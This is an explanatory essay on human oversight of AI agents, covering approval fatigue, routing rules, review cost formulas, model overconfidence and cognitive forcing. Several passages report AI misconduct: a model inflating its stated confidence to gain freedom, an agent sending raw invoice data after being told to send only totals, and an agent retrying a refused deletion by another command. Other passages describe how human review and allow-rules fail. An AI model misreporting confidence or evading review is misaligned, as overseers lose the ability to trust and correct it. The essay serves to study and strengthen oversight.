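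Deference also makes reviewers who use the same agent agree with one another. In the trial, coin flips determined which preferences the agents were instructed to have, so those preferences were spread evenly. Without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, according to KIberblick. If ten teams analyse the same question with this agent and defer as the participants did, their reports will mostly agree. A reader might take that as strong confirmation, although most of the agreement would come from one model's tendencies. Agreement from a second human reviewer who uses the same agent is weak confirmation for the same reason.

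Turner suggests that analysts should be able to explain how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. This is a better test than asking whether they relied on AI, because it doesn't require them to notice when they have deferred to it. In the cooperative's case, an analyst could rerun the estimate with each alternative and report whether the result crosses the board's threshold.

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues also told the agent to argue for one side, so it may have been more persistent than an ordinary agent. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, but a study of 50 people could easily miss such a difference.

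The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration does not fully rule out that they adjusted the plan to fit early results. Such an adjustment might matter for the two uncertain estimates, but it is unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points.

The agent also seems to have improved the technical work. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. But all 50 participants in the trial had an agent, and the coin flips decided only which options it favoured. The analyses without an agent were therefore not part of the randomised comparison, and the people who did them may have been less skilled or less motivated. Even if the improvement is real, it applies to flaws that an expert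 can identify, and the agent could still influence choices between defensible options just as strongly.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the analyst trial, the agent's own position influenced the person. A website can also mislead an agent while a person watches. To study this, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, each with one dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a ticked box that shares their data or an extra item in a shopping basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, on the other eight.

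Participants watched recordings of Operator at work, and could let the video play to approve its actions or skip the task if they disagreed. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in only 10, with four unchanged and two worse. Averaged across the tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent.

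Much of this improvement may have come from Operator. When the researchers tested it alone, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 websites, so a supervisor could succeed there by letting the video play. On the other five, it stopped to ask the user. Supervisors avoided the manipulation on those five 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone, which is a clear improvement but still means they failed almost half the time.

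| Websites where Operator asked the user | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Unnecessary request for personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information made hard to notice | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Only about 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the dark pattern. Participants often skipped tasks when the agent acted unexpectedly, for example by not reading all the terms and conditions. That caution is sensible, but the avoidance rate therefore includes people who stopped the agent without noticing the manipulation.

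People also noticed less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the item Operator had selected. One said of a shopping task, "I did not even see other ones." Someone who hasn't seen the alternatives can't tell whether the agent chose well.

Participants almost always examined Operator's action when it explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This contrasts with the reflexive approvals that Anthropic suspects in Claude Code. The difference may be because Operator asked only occasionally, but it may also be because the participants were volunteers in a one-hour session with a researcher on the call. No one has compared rare and frequent requests with the same agent and the same people.

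### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures come from the way companies design agents, and that using agents makes the failures worse. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their paper reviews other people's research without a new experiment.

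The argument begins with the workload of a user who has to finish a task and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The user therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Repeated prompts also cause approval fatigue.

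Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to agents. They add that beginners who delegate a task from the start may never learn enough to recognise mistakes in it.

Developers commonly use people's reactions to improve their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a company that treats approval as success may train its agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as users approve some actions they would have rejected after a proper check.

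The evidence supports the first part of the argument well. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and people noticed fewer manipulations when supervising Operator than when working alone. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), twenty professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that an American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. People who know less may delegate more, so the study can't separate the effect of delegating from the effect of being less able.

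There is much less evidence that oversight causes lasting damage. A tester who misses a dangerous command after 50 prompts may have recovered by the next morning. A test of lost skill would need to follow the same reviewers for months, and none of these studies did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this research does not show that engineers who approve an agent's commands become worse at judging them.

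The training loop is also still a hypothesis, but the Claude Code figures show why approvals would be a poor training signal. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 86% of those, as the testers did, and 97% of the rest. About 0.9% of the approved commands would still be dangerous, so a developer who treated approval as proof of a good action would learn almost nothing about which commands were safe.

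People working with an agent can judge much better than people working alone, at least in the short term, which counts against the broad claim that agents make their overseers worse. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent helped both by putting the emails in order of priority and by explaining its verdicts. However, Bono works at Microsoft, and an average improvement can hide worse performance on the cases the agent gets wrong, as happened with the mammograms.

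Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can take their time evaluating a search result, but must follow an agent's plan as it unfolds and authorise its steps. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they haven't stopped exercising judgement altogether. This fits a narrower version of the argument, that the form and frequency of requests for approval matter more than contact with agents as such.

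They also accept that better tools are part of the answer, and recommend automated checks for properties that don't need human judgement and limits that reserve people's attention for decisions that do. Auto mode largely follows this approach. Bainbridge's argument suggests that developers who no longer see routine commands may be less able to judge the high-stakes changes that Anthropic still wants them to review. But the testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command as they approved more routine ones, so approving routine prompts seems to be poor preparation for reviewing high-stakes changes.

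## Deciding which recommendations need a person

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a reviewer who has to approve every command will stop few of the dangerous ones. But letting the agent run everything without review is too risky where one mistake could delete a customer's data. An organisation therefore has to sort recommendations by kind and use reviewers only where they can change the result.

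### Sorting the recommendations

There are five ways to handle a given kind of recommendation.

| Route | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act and allow undo | Small losses that someone will notice and can reverse, such as a mislabelled support ticket | Nobody may notice in time |
| Act and read a batch later | Losses that build up slowly, such as small refunds | Harm continues until someone reads the batch |
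| Automated check | Errors that a rule or test can detect, such as a payment larger than the invoice | It misses errors its author did not foresee |
| Live review | Large or irreversible losses that a person could foresee from the evidence | Delay, cost and missed errors |
| Never automate | Large, irreversible losses that neither a check nor a reviewer would reliably catch | People have to do the work themselves |

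Whether a recommendation needs human review depends on how much harm it could do if it's wrong, whether someone could undo that harm, how often recommendations of that kind are wrong, and whether a reviewer could spot the errors. It makes sense to consider harm and reversibility first, because a recommendation that could do only minor, reversible harm doesn't need review, and nobody has to estimate its error rate. For example, checking ticket labels isn't worth a reviewer's time even if the model gets one in ten wrong, provided that the staff who open the tickets can correct the labels.

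Developers can often make an action easier to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and a recycle bin in place of permanent deletion. Developers could also delay outgoing emails by ten minutes. These measures reduce the loss from every wrong recommendation, however attentive the reviewer is. If an action can't be undone, the agent has to request approval before taking it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who is asked only after an irreversible action has been notified of it but has no control over it.

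Organisations can easily forget to ask whether the reviewer could tell if a recommendation was wrong. A contract in a language the clerk doesn't know should go to someone who can read it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues make a related point about fixing errors. They ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer with time for only 144. When they ranked by the chance of error, nearly all the selected answers were wrong, but only about 43 could be repaired with the available evidence. When they multiplied the chance of error by ease of repair and likely impact, the ranking selected about as many wrong answers, and 102 of them could be repaired.

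This was a calculation on a benchmark, with no human reviewers. The second ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, and it never selected for review answers that extended a finding beyond its evidence, because these are hard to repair. A reviewer can reject such an answer without knowing how to fix it, so ease of repair should count for less at a review gate than ease of recognition.

As a starting point, AWS suggests letting agents read information freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends using fixed rules to classify requests, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model classifying its requests. But if low-risk changes are common, requiring a reviewer for each could lead to the rubber-stamping AWS warns about. According to *The 2026 Singapore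 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declines high-risk tasks.

### When review pays for itself

For the cases in between, it helps to estimate how much loss review would prevent. Suppose an organisation can either accept every recommendation of some kind or have a person review each one. If a share p of the recommendations is wrong, the reviewer stops a share c of those (the catch rate), and each one stopped avoids a loss L, then review avoids an average loss of p × c × L per recommendation.

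Each review costs k in time and delay. The reviewer also stops a share f of the right recommendations, which make up 1 − p of the total, and each false rejection costs M. Review pays when

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × M

L is the loss that rejection avoids, which may be less than the full harm. For example, if an engineer rejects a useless restart, the service is still down.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, a wrong one costs $2,000, a review costs $10, and the reviewer rejects 2% of right recommendations at a cost of $100 each. Review then costs $10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $100 = $11.90 per recommendation. It saves 0.05 × 0.3 × $2,000 = $30 per recommendation if the reviewer catches 30% of the wrong recommendations, but only $5, which is less than it costs, if the reviewer catches 5% of them.

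The break-even catch rate in this example is 11.9%. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, which would be just above break-even, but about 5% late in a session, which would be well below it. A reviewer with a 5% catch rate is still worth the cost if a wrong recommendation does more than $4,760 of damage.

That compares review only with doing nothing, and an automated check may do better. Suppose a check stops 89% of the wrong recommendations, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, and blocks no correct ones. Only about 0.6% of the recommendations that pass are then wrong, so a reviewer who catches 30% of those errors saves about $3.50 per recommendation reviewed, while each review costs about $12. The reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere, unless the remaining errors are much more expensive than average.

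### Can the model's confidence decide?

The formula needs an estimate of p for each case, and the easiest one to get is the model's own. Developers can ask the model how sure it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the ideal cut-off for a reviewer who never errs is 1 − k/L. With the figures above, that reviewer should see every recommendation whose confidence is below 99.5%. The right cut-off also depends on the reviewer. With a catch rate of 30% and the same false rejections, it drops to 98%, and with a catch rate of 5% it drops to 88%.

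Stated confidence is too inaccurate for such fine distinctions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had them estimate whether each finished solution was right. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

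*READY or Not* (2026) explains that a confidence threshold works even when all the scores are too high, as long as riskier cases get lower scores. The three models barely did this. Given one success and one failure, they rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. It also raised the share to 64% for Claude and 57% for Gemini but did not help GPT, and with 100 tasks these changes could be due to chance. Newer models may do better, so an organisation should test the models it uses.

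Confidence is even less useful early in a long task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through web research tasks reported 77% confidence on average and went on to succeed 31% of the time. Average confidence was 65% at the last step, but by then most of the work was done.

Leaving the model to decide when to ask for help has similar problems. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate predictions from the available information would be. Some models escalated half their cases when that accuracy was about 54%, and others did so when it was above 91%. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when told the relative costs and given more time to reason. Training brought another model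 to 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught it the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do, but not how often it was right.

A model may also overstate its confidence when high confidence gives it more freedom. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a model its true chance of success and let its reported confidence affect whether a user trusted it. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. Training can make reported confidence more reliable, however. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding small models for matching their confidence to results made that confidence a usable early warning of failure. The models learned to predict which tasks they would probably fail, but not which attempts at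 the same task would fail.

Past reviews seem to be a better basis than the model's confidence for deciding which recommendations a person should check. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), Sinha and Pandey of the accounting software company Docyt analysed 541,621 reviews of a model's bookkeeping entries. They trained a program to predict from logged data whether a bookkeeper would confirm an entry. Reviewing the 20% of entries in which the bookkeeping model was least confident left 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed. Reviewing the 20% that the program rated least likely to be confirmed left 29.1% unreviewed.

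In a simulation, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) found a similar advantage for sorting cancer treatments into successive stages. Its method estimated reliability from physicians' decisions on similar patients. To bring the remaining errors down to 5%, it needed 28% less reviewing than routing by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than choosing cases at random. By these figures, stated confidence is a weak but useful signal, since routing by it needed about a quarter less reviewing than random choice.

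Estimates based on past reviews also miss the errors that reviewers missed. If bookkeepers habitually confirm a certain mistake, the records mark it as correct, and the program learns to let it through without review. Sinha and Pandey's 29.1% covers only the errors that bookkeepers corrected. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of the skipped cases, just as they do for alerts that a model closes.

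### Why reviewing everything can catch less

The calculation so far treats the catch rate as fixed, but people catch a smaller share of errors when they review more recommendations. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a week. 20 of the riskiest 100 are wrong, as are 9 of the next 300 and 3 of the other 600. The catch rate is 60% for a reviewer who sees 100 recommendations, 45% for one who sees 400 and 20% for one who sees all 1,000.

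| Recommendations reviewed | Wrong ones among them | Catch rate | Wrong ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Riskiest 400 | 29 | 45% | 13 |
| All 1,000 | 32 | 20% | 6 |

Reviewing everything stops half as many errors as reviewing the riskiest 100 recommendations. The 600 least risky contain only three errors, and reading them makes the reviewer worse at spotting the other 29. Reviewing 400 stops the most errors, but at the earlier prices it isn't worth going beyond 100, because the 300 extra reviews cost $3,000 and stop about one more error, which saves about $2,000. An added review is therefore worthwhile only if its expected savings exceed the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of errors missed elsewhere because the reviewer is less attentive.

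Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions a coding agent might take. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 72%. This difference follows from the assumed fatigue. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, so an organisation can't use the simulation to decide how many reviews to assign. A little experimental evidence supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending only selected cases to people caught about 15% more real problems than reviewing everything, at the same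 rate of false alarms.

Reviews also delay one another. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue for one team's attention. If the team is busy for a share ρ of its time, the average wait grows with ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). This factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. When work piles up, a reviewer who wants to keep it moving will reasonably check fewer recommendations and spend less time on each. The cost k should therefore include the delay to other cases, which makes k higher on a busy day.

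Several agents may share one reviewer, and each may ask questions without accounting for the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical study, proposes penalizing agents for the reviewer's attention each question uses, so that they search longer and ask less when the reviewer is busy. Agents should also keep working while they wait, and withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves.

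### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. But a person who approves a plan to "delete old logs" can't see that the agent will later name the wrong folder.

Plans can also mislead people. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. When people could edit the agent's plans, they improved some poor plans but made some good ones worse. Their involvement didn't help them judge when to trust the result, possibly because wrong plans often looked plausible.

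Approving actions one at a time also misses errors that develop over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

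Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers requests like this, half of which were unsafe. People who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a summary of the combined effect, with the original instruction and the relevant earlier steps, approved 24.2%, but they took twice as long and rejected 14% of the safe requests, compared with 8%. By the earlier formula, the fuller review would have a net value of about $42 per recommendation, compared with $27 for the short description, even if it doubled the cost from $10 to $20. However, real catch rates are probably lower, because few real requests are unsafe.

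A sensible compromise is to have a person review the plan, let software check that each action stays within it, and bring the person back for steps that can't be undone. The reviewer also needs separate ways to refuse one action and to refuse the whole approach, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. If the reviewer can refuse only the single action, an agent that may not delete a folder with one command might ask to do it with another.

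### How often to interrupt a long task

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat deciding where to put checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people use agents and found a common sequence. A person looks at the result and, if it is wrong, searches the earlier steps for the first error, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes the work from there.

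Their model calculates the expected time for each possible position of the next check. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and will next look after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. P(no error) is the product of the success rates of those steps, and R is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The diagnosis covers steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The program works backwards from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the j that gives the shortest time.

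One of their test tasks shows the trade-off. The agent fills a shopping basket in eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success and each taking 20 seconds to redo. It gets all eight right only 34% of the time. If step 2 goes wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds. But if the first error is at step 7, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the earlier check only shortens the search for the error.

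More reliable agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step task, the model's recommended schedule is to check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and only at the end if each step succeeds 99% of the time. The schedule also includes more checks around steps that are unusually likely to fail.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents. The scheduled checks cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Tasks with early errors took about 29% less time, but those with late errors took 4.5% more.

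In the model, only time counts, and a person who checks always recognises an error. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In the later test, six of every seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The schedule suits work that an agent can redo, such as editing a picture, but not a bank transfer, because redoing the step won't bring the money back. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

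### What an approval covers

Once a person approves an action, the software has to make sure the agent does exactly that. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't show which version of the file she saw or which rules were in force at the time. If the agent holds the password for the final action, it can also act without her approval. In October 2026, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues proposed in *Guarded Commits* that a separate program hold the password and carry out the action only if a valid approval record matches it.

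The record ties the approval to the exact item approved, the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the approval policy, and the path the work took through the system. The program identifies the item by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so any later change to the item invalidates the approval. Approval on one path doesn't count for another that requires a different kind of reviewer. These restrictions prevent the agent from using an approval for something the reviewer never saw, but they don't ensure the reviewer's decision is right.

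The program may reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the relevant context matches after the software removes irrelevant differences such as file order, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The program then writes a new record that points to the original decision. If any condition fails, a person reviews the case again.

Bindschaedler and colleagues allow rules that let some recommendations skip review, but not on the basis of "observed agreement alone". They require the rule's author to state which cases it covers, which errors the automated checks can and can't detect, and how to reverse a bad result. This is stricter than Microsoft's advice to automate whatever reviewers consistently approve. The stricter standard is useful because a reviewer who misses most errors can also approve consistently. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer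 catches 5% of those, there is a 78% chance that the reviewer will stop no wrong recommendations in 100 reviews. If the reviewer catches 30%, the chance is still 22%.

Bindschaedler and colleagues applied their method to 271,035 recorded decisions to see what would have happened if some reviews had been skipped. One rule skipped review of short machine-translated passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks of terminology and structure. The human translator had changed the text in about 63% of the additional cases this rule exempted from review. Many of those changes may have been stylistic, so 63% isn't an error rate, but the rule still exempted passages that its checks weren't adequate to assess. Disagreement across all the translations, including those that still went to a person, was only 10.6%, so an organisation that watched only the overall figure could have missed the problem.

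The narrowest rules did best. For code changes, skipping review when the change affected only documentation, or when an earlier decision matched, led to disagreement in about 1% of the skipped cases but avoided only 8.5% of reviews. These results come from old records rather than a test of the system in use.

### How routing rules decay

People add exceptions to a routing rule when review requests annoy them, and they rarely have a reason to remove one. In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run without approval. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

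An allow-rule for Python is broader than it sounds, because Python can run any instructions the agent writes, including ones that delete files. A developer who adds the rule to stop prompts about routine tests has removed review from almost everything the agent does. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with an allow-rule had one this broad, and in the second, about half did.

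Rules that people write in advance may also be weaker than they expect. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies written by the users blocked fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than approval of each action or review by a model did. Even when people had to approve each action, they approved most of the ones that exceeded that authority.

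In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the classifier still checks those commands. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and never approving every future action of a given type. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh approval at set intervals. Reviewers can start renewing approvals out of habit, so each renewal request should list what the rule has allowed since the last approval and include a few of those cases for the reviewer to check.

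## Getting the reviewer to think before accepting

A routing rule can send the right recommendation to a person, who may still approve it in two seconds. Some designers try to prevent this by changing when the advice appears or making acceptance take more than a click. Making people think before they can accept advice is called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

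### The 2021 meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one.

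Two of the designs showed people the suggestion and an explanation at once. Three others each added a forcing step. People had to either click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first and then revise it if they wished, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

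| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing steps, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also made less use of right suggestions. At these rates, a forcing step improves accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. It can still be worthwhile below that level if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

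The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user ratings may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

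Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. They concluded that forcing mainly helped high scorers. This was true for the complete answer, which included the best replacement. But for choosing the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Without a forcing step, high scorers followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers.

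### Why answering first can work, and how it fails

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first tends to use it as a starting point. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that an AI system's predictions pulled pathologists' judgements towards them, more strongly under time pressure. Reviewers who answer before seeing the recommendation have an independent judgement to compare with it. If the two differ and only one answer can be right, the reviewer knows that at least one of them is wrong.

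That warning helps only if the reviewer acts on it. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that conflict with the reviewer's first answer, and g the share of those conflicts in which the reviewer gives way. If reviewers never reconsider when they agree with the model, then

catch rate = d × (1 − g)

With d at 80% and g at 60%, the catch rate is 32%. The 60% is how often participants in the analyst trial gave up their own position when the agent disagreed. People might hold out more often against a real error, but the trial did not test this. Telling reviewers to stand firm is a poor remedy, because they would also reject more correct recommendations when their own first answer was wrong.

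A recorded first answer also lets an organisation measure how often reviewers give way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. This is more informative than the rate of agreement, which includes cases where the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

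weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a clerk first proposes a $100 refund, sees the agent propose $200 and settles on $150, the clerk has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the change improved the decision.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the recommendation can fail if they give a token answer. If any entry reveals the recommendation, a hurried engineer can enter "restart" every time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) points out that most designs lift the restriction after a set time or action, which doesn't require any thought. An organisation can check for first answers that take only a second or never vary, though identical answers may be correct if the cases are alike.

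The reviewer may also anchor on their own mistake. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that people who answer before seeing the AI's output interpret it in light of their own prediction. A reviewer who has already blamed a software change for the memory fault may dismiss good evidence of another cause.

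Answering before seeing the recommendation also takes time, which the reviewer may not have. *Who Thinks First?* cites a 2026 study in which early access to a language model helped people think critically under time pressure but could hurt their critical thinking when they had enough time. Judgement-first review therefore suits the engineer woken at 3:47 a.m. poorly.

### Tests with language models

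Advice from a language model is often a paragraph or a plan, so a reviewer can accept part of it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used a model to write customer-support answers based on a document. Some of the model's answers contained invented facts. The forcing steps, which included formulating an answer and reading the document first, improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented facts. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A study of 34 people could have missed a moderate benefit, but this habit of combining answers is a reason to make reviewers choose one when the answers conflict.

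*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking reviewers questions about a model's plan. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

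The abstract reports that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance the most. But it was significantly better than only the what-if question, and none of the three designs differed significantly from the Proceed button. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question as more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, suggests that the assumptions question made people less accurate. However, that analysis may have predicted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw figures, and it shows people doing better on tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. If the outcome was reversed, the analysis suggests that the question helped. Unless Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, their study is weak evidence either way.

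Requiring reviewers to give reasons has produced the most encouraging result. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied 129 students who had written a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were deliberately flawed; one cited fictitious references, for example, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only had to decide. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, so the requirement didn't make them reject suggestions indiscriminately.

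Many of the reasons students gave were superficial, and Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec can't say exactly why the requirement worked. It may have helped just by slowing students down. Students also had to justify acceptances as well as rejections, so neither choice was less work. A review step that requires a reason only for rejection, as hospital prescribing software often does for overrides, makes accepting easier. Requiring a reason only for acceptance could increase false rejections.

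Reviewers can also copy the agent's reason, as most participants in the analyst trial did. Asking them which fact they checked may be better. An answer such as "The supplier's account number matches the last payment" is harder to copy from a recommendation that doesn't mention the account, and someone else can verify it.

Steps that force reviewers to think before accepting can therefore reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, but no design has done so consistently with language models. In the experiments, the advice was wrong a quarter of the time for the meals, half the time for the proposals and in three tasks out of five for the writing plans, rates that differ from those at most review gates. None of the experiments followed people for weeks, so we don't know whether requiring a reason still works after a reviewer has written one 500 times.

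### Questions and arguments in place of an answer

A designer can also leave out the recommendation. Holmberg and colleagues describe a "reflection machine" that asks questions about the person's own analysis. In the memory example, it might ask the engineer why the fault came back after the January restart.

"Evaluative AI" presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. An engineer deciding how to fix a faulty service would see that a restart worked in January and takes little time, but also that the fault returned and that restarting may erase evidence of a memory leak. The engineer would see similar evidence for and against adding memory and investigating further.

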